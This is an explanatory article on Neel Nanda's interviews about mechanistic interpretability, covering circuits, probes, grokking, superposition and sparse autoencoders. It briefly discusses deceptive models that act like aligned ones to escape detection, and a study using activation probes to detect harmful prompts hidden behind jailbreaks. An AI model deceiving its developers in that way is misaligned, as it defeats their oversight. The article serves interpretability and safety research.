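# Neel Nanda's podcast interviews on how to do interpretability research, 2023 to 2026

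## Who Neel Nanda is, the interviews, and the concepts they use

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal numbers produce its outputs. Since 2023, Nanda has explained in long podcast interviews how he picks problems, what he counts as evidence and how newcomers can enter the field. In 2023 he hoped to reverse-engineer whole models, but in December 2025 he and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned to solving problems that matter directly for safety.

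Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and never did a PhD. He was about to go into finance, but instead spent a year on three short research placements: theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, fairness and robustness at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He recalled in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that nothing he did there "really clicked". He then joined the AI company Anthropic to work under Chris Olah, who founded the field with studies of image models. There he co-wrote two papers on the inner workings of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, though he gives Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson most of the credit. After leaving Anthropic, he worked independently and wrote a paper he does claim as largely his own, which analysed how a tiny model had learned to do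 modular addition. He joined DeepMind in early 2023 as an individual researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity's podcast, that he ended up in the job "by accident". His *About Me* page still listed him as team lead in June 2026. *Neel Nanda*, his profile at the research training programme MATS, where he has mentored about 50 people, adds the title of Senior Research Scientist.

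### The interviews

The first of the long interviews came out in February 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk whose host, Daniel Filan, had worked with Nanda during one of the placements. Tim Scarfe of Machine Learning Street Talk released a conversation of more than four hours, *Neel Nanda – Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), on 18 June. Some podcast directories date it to October 2023, which cannot be right, because Michaël Trazzi asks Nanda about things he had told Scarfe in an earlier-released episode of The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023). Trazzi released that episode on 21 September and gives 3 August as the recording date. Scarfe's podcast returned to Nanda's work in *Neel Nanda* (2024), and Rob Wiblin recorded two episodes with Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025.

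| Released | Podcast | Host | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | AXRP, episode 19 | Daniel Filan | transcript of about 35,000 words | Three papers on what transformers learn |
| 18 June 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Tim Scarfe | 4 h 10 min | How models represent information |
| 21 September 2023 | The Inside View | Michaël Trazzi | 2 h 4 min | Research method; experiments on small models |
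| 7 December 2024 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Tim Scarfe | 3 h 42 min (one directory lists 4 h 43 min) | Sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal numbers into readable parts |
| September 2025 | 80,000 Hours, part 1 | Rob Wiblin | – | What interpretability can do for safety |
| September 2025 | 80,000 Hours, part 2 | Rob Wiblin | – | Careers and research advice |

The Future of Life Institute released two more conversations with Nanda in the same month as the AXRP episode, *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (2023) and *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), both aimed at beginners. No transcript of an interview with Nanda on Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution was available. The guests on that podcast's episode *Mechanistic Interpretability* are Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the company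 Goodfire.

### From "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris"

Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent language model ranks "Paris" as the most likely next word. Tracing how the model processes this text introduces most of the vocabulary Nanda uses.

The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and simple arithmetic for combining them with the input. Training sets the parameters, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes while processing a particular input, so the Eiffel Tower sentence and a sentence about the Colosseum produce different activations. Researchers can see all the parameters and activations, but, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, "We just don't know what any of it means." Training rewards only good predictions, so there is no reason to expect the parameters to be readable. On AXRP, he compared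 interpreting a model to working back from a compiled program to its source code.

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 50,000. Nanda says "Eiffel Tower" becomes four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model has learned by predicting the next token at every position in an enormous amount of text, and information inside it can pass only from earlier positions to later ones. So it has to predict "Paris" from the numbers at the last position, which holds the token "in". The word "in" has nothing to do with France, so the model must bring the information there from earlier in the sentence.

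Each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the layer

Diagrams of neural networks usually show this addition as a thin bypass around a stack of layers. Nanda instead draws it as a wide central channel with small layers at its side. He told The Inside View that he does this because the vector that goes around a layer is much larger than what the layer adds, and because a layer's output often passes several other layers before a later one uses it.

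After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream at "in" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The stream at that point is a sum of everything the layers wrote there. The map is linear, so the score for "Paris" is a sum too, if one sets aside a rescaling step just before the map:

score(Paris) = u·x₀ + u·f₁ + u·f₂ + …

Here u is the vector that the map uses for "Paris", x₀ is the starting vector, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the layers' outputs. Each term shows how much one layer pushed towards "Paris", and researchers can split the terms further, down to single components of a layer. A cruder trick, the logit lens, skips the last several layers and applies the final map to the unfinished stream. Nanda says the prediction is often already decent, though this varies between models.

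Only attention layers move information between positions, and each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the receiving position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query and a key determines how much weight each of these positions gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then adds the weighted values to the receiving position's stream. Nanda explains that the query describes the information sought, the key describes the information available, and the value is the information that is moved.

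Attention weights are easy to plot, which is one reason why, as Nanda told Filan, researchers were much better at interpreting heads than neurons. But the plots are easy to misread. By layer ten, the stream at "Tower" may hold mostly information that earlier heads moved there from other positions, so a large weight on "Tower" may have nothing to do with the word itself. And because a head's weights must add up to one, a head with nothing to contribute to a sentence still has to put them somewhere, often on the first token, which can make "The" look like the most important word in the sentence.

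The other layers, called MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron), work on one position at a time. A linear map turns the stream into, say, 4,000 numbers. A simple function then acts on each number separately, roughly by setting negative ones to zero, and a second linear map writes the result back into the stream. Each of the 4,000 numbers is a neuron.

Nanda used these parts on AXRP to sketch how a model might produce "Paris". Heads bring "E", "iff" and "el" to the position of "Tower". Neurons there respond to exactly that sequence and write "Paris" into the stream, and heads in later layers copy it to the end of the sentence. He took the outline from a paper on factual recall by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, and called its evidence "reasonably suggestive". The step with the neurons was his own prediction. The sketch is a good example of the kind of explanation the field is after,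 but it is weaker as a report of what anyone had found.

### Features as directions

To speak of neurons writing "Paris" into a list of numbers is to assume some kind of code. Nanda uses the word feature for a property of the input that the model computes and stores: this text is in English, this is a European landmark, the next word should be a city. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store features as directions in the space of activations. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, and a₁, a₂ and so on measure how strongly each feature is present, then an activation vector x is roughly

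x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

A later layer can recover a₁ by taking the dot product x·d₁. The result is exact if the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. In the simplest case, a₁ is 1 when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and 0 when it isn't. Nanda's main argument for the hypothesis comes from the architecture. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, which amounts to a projection onto a direction, so the next layer can directly use a feature stored as a direction.

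In the special case where a neuron responds to only one thing, such as cats, the feature's direction is that neuron's own axis. Many neurons in language models seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which Nanda accepted in 2023, is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Recent work challenges this explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues as a working hypothesis that the field misread its classic examples, and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also describes neurons as sparse, predictable units with concise descriptions. If they are right, the single neuron is a better place to start than Nanda thought.

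His own best evidence for directions comes from the board game Othello. Other researchers had trained a model to predict the next move in a game and had found the state of the board in its activations, but only with non-linear classifiers. No direction seemed to stand for "this square is black". Nanda did find directions when he looked for whether the piece on a square belonged to the player whose turn it was. The model had to predict moves for both sides, so "mine" and "theirs" were more useful than black and white. The earlier search for linear classifiers failed because a direction for "mine" indicates black on one turn and white on the next, so no single linear classifier for black can work on all turns.

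The result supports the hypothesis, but it is unclear what would count against it, because when a search for a direction fails, the researcher may have looked for the wrong feature.

### Circuits, activation patching and probes

A circuit is the part of a model's parameters that carries out one specific task. An example would be the heads and neurons that take in "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower" and produce the feature "this is the Eiffel Tower". In early 2023 the field had no settled standard for what counts as finding a circuit, and Nanda told Filan that it was hard to get other researchers to agree on a standard.

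He counted activation patching among the existing methods that reveal something "real and reliable". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves all the activations, then runs it on a sentence about the Colosseum, for which the model would normally answer "Rome". During the second run, the researcher replaces a single activation, such as the residual stream at one position after one layer, with the one saved from the same place in the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carries the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position of interest.

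Nanda reported that most replacements make no difference and a few make a very large one. In early layers, the replacements that matter are at the last token of "Colosseum". Over a band of middle layers, the effect shifts to the last token of the sentence, and after that, replacements at the landmark's position no longer have an effect. This fits the sketch above, in which the model looks up the fact at the landmark and then moves it to the end.

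Patching misses what the two runs have in common. Both sentences are in English and both call for a city, so in both runs the model computes much the same thing about the language and the kind of answer needed. Copying that computation from one run to the other changes nothing, no matter how much the answer depends on it.

Deleting a component to see how much worse the model does can make an important component look useless, though it seems the more obvious experiment. Nanda's example was a study by the nonprofit Redwood Research of how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. One head greatly raised the score of the correct word. When the researchers deleted it, the model did about as well as before because other heads changed their output, which made up for the loss.

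A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. To test whether a model has computed that a landmark is in France, a researcher collects sentences about landmarks inside and outside France, records the activations at some layer, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups. A linear probe computes w·x + b from the activations x and classifies the landmark as in France if the result is positive, so w is a candidate for the feature's direction. If the probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the model has computed the property.

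Nanda warned listeners of The Inside View against that conclusion in 2023. He said probing is "a purely correlational technique", so it does not guarantee that the model uses what the probe finds. The probe may also do the computation itself. He imagined a very poor language model with GPT-3 attached as the probe. The combination would easily tell nouns from verbs, but this would not show what the poor model had worked out. He therefore wanted probes too simple to compute anything on their own, and admitted that this is hard to achieve.

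Even a linear probe can combine information that the model itself has not combined, as another of Nanda's examples shows. He used the phrase "social security", but the same reasoning applies to "Eiffel Tower". Suppose that the stream at "Tower" contains one direction for "the current token is Tower" and another for "the previous token was el". A probe that adds the two directions, with a threshold too high for either to pass alone, detects the Eiffel Tower perfectly, though the model may never have combined them. To find out whether it has, the researcher has to intervene again, changing the activations only along w, and see whether the model still answers "Paris".

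## 2023: full reverse engineering as the goal, and how to do the research

In early 2023, Nanda's goal was to recover the algorithm that a single trained network runs, even if this took a lot of time and effort. He told AXRP that understanding the finished network came first, and that someone who understood it could then work out what had happened during training.

One of his reasons was that the work is fun, but the more serious one was safety. An AI system may behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has learned to deceive them or to exploit flaws in its training. Nanda told The Inside View that a sufficiently capable deceptive model would have reason to act exactly like an aligned one, so at some point developers could only tell the two apart by looking at the algorithms inside.

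This is a good argument for looking inside models, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the whole algorithm. Nanda said on AXRP that the main task could plausibly be to find a few particular circuits, such as those for deception or for a model's awareness of its own situation, and that this would be much easier. He also treated success as a matter of degree. If a large team needed two years to check one model for signs of misalignment, that would be "reasonably useful", and a check that took a day would be more useful.

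Nanda worried that helping researchers understand networks could also help companies build more powerful ones, and he called this by far his strongest guess for how his own work could turn out badly. One possible case was a new architecture called S4. Its designers had compared it at length with induction heads, a circuit he had helped to study, and he suspected that the circuit had partly inspired the design.

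Near the end of the interview, Nanda raised an objection that Filan had not, which was that perhaps none of this can work. The field's successes were mostly on neat, algorithmic tasks, often in tiny models, and critics could fairly call them cherry-picked. Nanda conceded that the evidence was just as consistent with methods that work up to some level of difficulty and then fail entirely. He said it was "completely plausible that the field is just doomed". He was optimistic mainly because he had been too pessimistic before. He had not expected anyone to make sense of neurons in image models, and then had not expected the approach to carry over to language models. But these surprises came from the same sort of neat cases, so they do little to answer the objection. By his count, researchers understood three circuits in real language models well, and he wanted at least twenty.

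### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda's best evidence that full reverse engineering is possible was a one-layer transformer he had trained to add modulo 113. The show notes for his first Machine Learning Street Talk interview also list it as a reason for his optimism, along with his warning that superposition was one of the field's biggest open problems.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The model receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and scores each of the 113 possible answers c.

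Nanda found that it turns numbers into angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number from 1 to 112, and represent a by a rotation through the angle wa. To add a and b, the model combines the two rotations, and the clock's wrap-around comes free because a full turn changes nothing. Two school identities do the combining:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

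The model then rotates back by wc for each candidate answer, which gives the score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

With a = 100 and b = 50, the score for c = 37 is cos(113w). Since 113w = 2πk, the angle is k complete turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. For every other c, the angle is not a whole number of turns, so the score is lower.

With only one frequency, though, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. For k = 1, the wrong answers 36 and 38 both score 0.998. The model therefore adds up the scores from five or six frequencies. Suppose one of the others is k = 15, where 38 scores only 0.67. The closest wrong answers at that frequency are 22 and 52, which scored poorly at k = 1. When the two scores are added, 37 gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.83.

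The embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. This is easier than it sounds, because a table with 113 entries can hold any function of 113 inputs. Nanda told The Inside View that people who marvel at a network learning trigonometry should remember that it "memorized 113 numbers". Attention brings the information about a and b together at the "=" token. The neurons then multiply the sines and cosines of wa by those of wb, which is the hard part. The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the output weights can store them.

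Nanda checked these claims separately. He measured how much of every possible sine and cosine wave the embedding contained. About ten components were large, two for each of five frequencies, and the rest were almost zero. The neurons fell into one cluster per frequency. He could approximate every neuron in a cluster as a mixture of nine terms: a constant, the four waves in a or b alone, and their four products. The model did about as well as before when he deleted everything in the neurons' outputs that these terms did not cover. The output weights used only two combinations of the nine terms, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as the identities require.

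That is strong evidence, because a wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to pass so many specific tests. Nanda stared at the weights of this one-layer, one-task model for a week and a half before he saw the algorithm, then took another week or two to refine it. He hoped that large language models add in a similar way, but his evidence was only suggestive and came from another toy model, trained on ordinary base-10 addition. He and his students extended the algorithm to other mathematical groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*, though critics soon disputed their account.

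### Three phases of grokking

Nanda had chosen modular addition because of a puzzle called grokking. Researchers at OpenAI had trained small models on about a third of the possible examples of tasks like this one. The models soon got all of these right but did terribly on the rest. When the researchers kept training on the same examples for a very long time, the models abruptly became good at the ones they had never seen. This was odd because the models had long been perfect on the training data.

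Once he knew the finished algorithm, Nanda could look for it earlier in training, and he divided the process into three phases. The first is memorisation, in which the model stores the training answers. It does worse than random guessing on other sums, because nothing in training teaches it to be unsure about them. In the second phase, circuit formation, the model slowly shifts from the stored answers to the rotation algorithm. Its performance appears to plateau, staying excellent on the training data and awful on unseen sums, where noise from the stored answers drowns out the new algorithm. The last phase is cleanup. Training includes weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters, and once the rotations work well enough, the model sheds the parameters it had used for memorising. The error on unseen sums collapses only when this noise is suddenly removed, which is why the gradual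 learning looks sudden.

The evidence Nanda found most compelling is a measure called excluded loss. Loss is the model's error, so lower is better. For each of the five frequencies, he deleted cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) from the neurons' outputs, ten directions in all, and measured the loss on the training data. This should greatly increase the loss of a model that relies on rotations but hardly affect one that only memorises. Early in training, excluded loss was about as low as the ordinary training loss. During circuit formation it rose until it was worse than random, while the ordinary training loss stayed very low. So the model had come to depend on rotations even for sums it had once memorised, well before this showed in its results on unseen sums.

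For a second measure, restricted loss, Nanda did the reverse, keeping only the ten directions and testing the model on unseen sums. This loss fell well before the ordinary test loss. It also fell much further during cleanup, which suggests that the last two phases overlap. Excluded loss assumes that memorisation doesn't use the same ten directions. Nanda admitted to Filan that this was not obviously true, though he thought the assumption was probably fine.

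The paper does not establish why the cleanup is so quick. On AXRP, Nanda offered some guesses. Removal may speed up as it proceeds, because the fewer stored answers remain, the less useful they are. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, may also contribute. And circuits in general may form abruptly, since each component is of little use until the others exist.

The title *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* points to a more ambitious use for these measures, warning of a new ability before it suddenly appears. Filan asked how far they could do this if nobody knows which circuit to look for. Nanda took this as a criticism and sharpened it by asking what use a progress measure is without a threshold at which something happens. He called this "just a correct criticism" and added that he had needed to understand the finished circuit before he could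 build the measures.

He had tried to forecast grokking by extrapolating from the model's outputs. At epoch 8,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), his method predicted that the model would grok at about epoch 11,000, and as he remembered it, it did so at about 10,500. But the method worked only when he set it up with data from all of training, including the part he was trying to predict, so excluded loss can explain a past jump well but can't yet predict the next one.

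### Three modes of research

Nanda told The Inside View that he works in three ways. When he has a guess about what a model is doing, he asks what else would be true if he were right and runs experiments to confirm it. When the experiments go so well that he starts to suspect himself of wishful thinking, he looks for ones that would prove him wrong. When he is too confused to have a guess, he tries to gain "surface area" on the problem by plotting things and following up whatever makes him curious, without much of a plan.

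Nanda said the third mode had been the most productive because his biggest insights seemed to come from it. Modular addition suggests a reason, since a researcher who tested only the ways people add numbers would never have reached sines and cosines. Still, it was possible to guess the algorithm, as a researcher at DeepMind had come up with it independently.

Trazzi saw a contradiction between Nanda's advice to form hypotheses and his repeated advice, on Machine Learning Street Talk a few months earlier, to be willing to be surprised. Nanda replied that both were right. A hypothesis gives a researcher somewhere to start, and it is hard to notice a surprise without first expecting something. He suggested setting a timer for five minutes and brainstorming explanations. Someone who comes up with four is in a much stronger position than someone who comes up with none, as long as they remember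 that all four may be wrong.

His work on Othello is a good example of the two together. Many readers were excited that a model trained on moves had learned to represent the state of the board. Nanda was also puzzled that the original work had needed non-linear probes, because he expected models to store features as directions. The features did turn out to be directions, but surprisingly they stood for "mine or theirs" rather than "black or white".

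He explained to The Inside View why he would not have guessed this. A person following a game updates the board after every move, so black and white are the natural labels. A transformer can't keep a running board and has to compute the whole position in parallel, so it doesn't have that reason to prefer black and white. He had been wrong about the labels, but his general belief about directions held up.

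Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, arranged much the same activities as stages. The researcher begins with exploration to gain surface area, moves to understanding by gathering enough evidence for a few key hypotheses, and ends with distillation into a written result. The 2023 modes had no fixed order, and none covered writing up.

### What counted as evidence

Nanda thought that machine learning had taught interpretability researchers some bad habits. He approved of its empiricism, but he told The Inside View that the field's focus on raising benchmark scores was "fundamentally the wrong mindset" for interpretability. He believed that there is a right answer about which algorithm a model has learned, and that summary statistics can miss it. He also preferred depth to breadth. When people asked how he knew that an algorithm he had found in one model would appear in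 another, he said he didn't know. He later came to value measurable tasks much more, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

Without benchmark scores, researchers need another way to catch mistakes. On AXRP, Nanda distinguished exploratory techniques, which help a confused researcher form hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis properly. Plotting data and looking for patterns is exploratory and depends heavily on judgement. He thought the best step so far towards confirming hypotheses was causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research algorithm that tests whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour, but he suspected that it could fail to distinguish some rival hypotheses.

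He also distinguished rigorous techniques, such as activation patching, from suggestive ones. One popular suggestive technique, which Nanda warned can mislead, is to collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and look for a theme. For example, if the top ten texts are all recipes and the neuron responds most to "knife" in "carving knife", a researcher might call it a carving-knife neuron. Researchers had found a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to be about dates and facts when they used Wikipedia text, but about song lyrics and other things when they used different text. Nanda still wanted to use the technique, but with "heavy caution".

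Researchers often make the simpler mistake of computing a number, deciding that it looks big and treating it as a discovery. Nanda recommended comparing it with a baseline, such as the same number computed after shuffling the data, rotating the activations at random or just guessing. The comparison sometimes shows that the original number is unremarkable.

Deletion experiments can fail in the opposite direction, by hiding something real, as when other heads in GPT-2 Small made up for the loss of a deleted head. Filan asked how Redwood's researchers knew that the deleted head was important. One way was activation patching. Another was to apply the model's final linear map to the head's output, which showed that the head strongly raised the score of the correct word. After the deletion, a head that had been lowering that score stopped doing so, and another took over the deleted head's job.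 Nanda guessed that these backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The deletion showed that the model can manage without the head, but the researchers had wanted to know whether the model normally uses it.

Such traps seem like a good reason to ask for several kinds of evidence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which Nanda co-wrote at Anthropic, has six numbered arguments, and Filan asked whether the number should impress readers.

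An induction head continues repeated text. If "James Bond" has already appeared and the text reaches "James" again, the head raises the score of "Bond" as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which writes into the residual stream at "Bond" that the previous token was "James". That information lets the induction head's query at the second "James" match the key at "Bond", and the induction head then copies "Bond" forward.

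The paper's main claim is that these heads account for much of in-context learning, the ability to use text from much earlier in the input to predict the next token. Nanda and his colleagues found them in every model they examined, up to 13 billion parameters. The heads appeared during a short stretch of training, when the models also became much better at in-context learning. The timing supports the claim, but something else could have caused both changes.

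Nanda told Filan that the number of arguments matters less than how correlated they are, because arguments that share an assumption can all fail together. He called the sixth argument "kind of cheating" because it only extended the other five from small models to large ones. Some of the evidence also depended on identifying which heads count as induction heads.

One experiment avoided that assumption by changing the models' architecture so that each key mixed in information from the position before it. This does the earlier head's job, so even a one-layer model can perform induction. If the two-head circuit causes the sudden improvement, the altered models should not show it, and altered one-layer models should be much better at in-context learning than ordinary ones. Both predictions came true. This is better evidence than another correlation would have been, because the researchers used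 their account of the mechanism to predict the effect of a change.

Nanda pointed out that it doesn't prove every induction head in a large model works this way. Redwood had found that even in a two-layer model, the strict rule of matching a single token explained only part of what the heads did. They did significantly better if they could also match several of the preceding words, which makes sense, since a repeated "Red cat found in" is much more informative than a repeated "in". Nanda had not checked this result himself, but he found it plausible enough to tell Filan that a claim in one of his earlier papers, that small models combine heads in only one simple way, was "probably just wrong".

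## 2023 to 2025: superposition, sparse autoencoders and probes

The modular addition network had one task, and each input number had 113 possible values. A language model stores information about far more people, places and phrases than it has neurons. In 2023 Nanda told The Inside View that how it does this was "probably the big open problem in the field".

His best guess was superposition. Reserving a neuron for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, would be wasteful because almost no text mentions him. A model could instead use 50 neurons that all fire for Yudkowsky, each adding a little to a "Yudkowsky" direction in the residual stream. Each neuron would also fire for about 100 other people, with a different 100 for each neuron. When Yudkowsky comes up, all 50 neurons add to his direction, but only one adds to the direction of a person who shares just that neuron with him, so later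 layers can easily tell which person was mentioned.

This needs many directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but the number that are almost at right angles, with dot products of about 0.1, grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference. When one feature is present at strength 1, a later layer that measures a neighbouring feature gets 0.1 instead of zero.

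Nanda distinguished two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one of two overlapping features is present, so the model gets a strong signal for one and a weak signal for the other, and can ignore the weak one. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and it is much harder to work out what is going on. If each feature appears independently with probability p, then exactly one appears with probability 2p(1 − p) and both appear with probability p². (Nanda gave the first as 2p − p², which is the probability of at least one, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.) For p = 1/1,000, alternating interference is about 2,000 times as common as simultaneous interference. Superposition therefore does less harm when features are rarer.

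Researchers at Anthropic had seen this happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then recover it. The networks used superposition more when the features were rarer. Nanda said he would have wrongly predicted that nobody would learn anything from such an artificial setup. He still doubted that the triangles and tetrahedra in which the networks arranged their features would appear in real models.

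For real models, he cited *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a paper led by Wes Gurnee, whom he was mentoring. Gurnee trained probes that could use only the best one, two, five or ten neurons. This limit makes it hard for a probe to detect a phrase like "social security" by combining the separate words itself, a problem Nanda had warned about. The probe does well only if the model has neurons for the phrase. The researchers found such neurons for compound words, and the neurons seemed to be in superposition.

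Compound words are ideal for superposition because a single token can't complete both "social security" and "blood pressure", so the two never interfere by being active at once. Nanda thought it "kind of embarrassing" that this was basically the first real case study of superposition in a language model. It is also the easiest possible case, and provides little evidence about features that do appear together. Nanda suggested a causal test, deleting neurons until the model forgets the phrase "social security", but did not know how many it would take. The 2026 papers by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues argue that single neurons are more readable than the field believed, which challenges this account more than anything Nanda knew of in 2023.

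### How a sparse autoencoder works

If models do use superposition, researchers need a way to recover the directions without knowing in advance what they mean. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is meant to do this. It rests on two assumptions that Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours: concepts correspond to directions, and almost all concepts are irrelevant almost all of the time. For example, a model has information about the 80,000 Hours podcast but hardly ever uses it. A direction picked at random would mix many concepts and be slightly active on all sorts of text, so an SAE is designed to find directions that matter a lot on a few inputs and not at all on the rest.

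An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, called latents, most of which should be zero. The decoder has one learned direction for each latent and adds them up again:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant vector

Training runs the language model on billions of words, collects its activations, and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

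loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that are not zero)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Some SAEs penalise the total size of the latents instead of their number. An SAE's width is its number of latents. Nanda said 100,000 was common, and the largest SAE he had seen had 12 or 16 million.

For example, an SAE for two-dimensional activations might have three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and no constant vector. If the encoder starts from dot products with these directions, it gets 3, 4 and 5 for x = (3, 4). Keeping all three gives x̂ = (6, 8), which is far from x. Keeping only the first two gives exactly (3, 4), and so does keeping only the third, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both of these answers have zero reconstruction error, but with λ = 0.5 the sparsity penalty is 1 for the first and 0.5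 for the second, so training favours the explanation with one concept.

Real activations are messier. For x = (3.2, 3.9), the third latent alone gives about (3.02, 4.03), with a squared error of 0.05. Using the first two latents would remove the error but raise the penalty by 0.5, so the SAE uses only the third and loses a little information.

The encoder needs a rule for setting latents to zero. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest values, so with k = 1 it keeps only the 5 in the example. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a learned threshold, and the encoder leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A threshold of 4.5 for all three latents would have the same effect here. Unlike a top-k SAE, a JumpReLU SAE can use many latents on one token and few on the next.

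An SAE's latents come without labels, so researchers guess what each one means by looking at the text on which it fires. Nanda compared this to solving a puzzle and sometimes getting it wrong.

### The craze of 2024

Two groups, one at Anthropic and one at the training programme MATS, applied SAEs to language models in 2023 and found things they had not expected. Anthropic's first model had only one layer, but its SAE contained three latents for Base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. One fired on Base64 that encoded ordinary text rather than random gibberish. Anthropic later found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in almost all its answers, including a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs.

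Nanda thought SAEs were worth a lot of effort because they could be a "game changer". In a 2024 progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team also released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for Google's open model Gemma 2. According to Nanda, this took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3.

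The contents list for Nanda's December 2024 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *Neel Nanda*, gives nearly two hours to SAEs, from the mathematics to storage costs, with about ten minutes headed "Core Challenges and Solutions". The episode's page gives no recording date, so the interview can't establish how far his doubts about SAEs had developed by that December. He was weighing up the method in public that year, however. The abstract of his invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), describes a plan to assess how well SAEs worked and what their biggest problems were.

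One of these problems, feature absorption, follows directly from the loss. Researchers want directions that people can understand, but that is hard to define, so they optimise sparsity and hope that it produces such directions. Nanda gives the example of a model that represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is elephant". Both are true of "elephant", so an SAE that represented them separately would activate two latents and incur two sparsity penalties. It can avoid one by building "starts with E" into the elephant latent. The general latent then means something like "starts with E, but is not elephant", plus other exceptions. Similarly, a large SAE may have latents for Einstein and Feynman that each absorb "male scientist", so someone checking whether the model is representing a man finds only the Einstein latent. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, reduces the problem substantially.

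Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, described another problem. Penalizing the number of active latents controls only how often latents fire on average. An SAE can keep that average low with a few latents that fire constantly and many that rarely fire, and the high-frequency latents are often hard to interpret. The team added a penalty on the square of each latent's firing rate, which largely removed the high-frequency latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

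Researchers can fix flaws like these one at a time without learning whether SAEs are useful. Nanda pointed out that nobody knows whether catching a deceptive model requires an SAE that preserves 90% of the model's performance or 99%, or whether that figure is even relevant.

### SAEs against plain probes

Nanda's team therefore tested SAEs on a task that other methods could also do. The task was to use Gemma 2's activations to detect harmful requests, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop the model from refusing. Smith and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

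The hard part was getting the classifiers to generalise to new kinds of prompts. The team trained them on 4,046 prompts with four jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character in a television drama, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The researchers expected a probe on a few SAE latents to do well on the new prompts. If the latents stood for real concepts such as danger or violence, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than an ordinary linear probe, which can use any direction.

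The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect on the unseen jailbreaks. A probe on the single best SAE latent could not fit the training data. An SAE probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The most informative comparison used a linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x, instead of on x itself. This removes the limit on the number of latents, so any drop in the probe's score must come from information the SAE failed to preserve. That information hardly mattered on ordinary test prompts, where the score fell by about 0.002 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It mattered more on the unseen jailbreaks, where the score fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 after the extra training.

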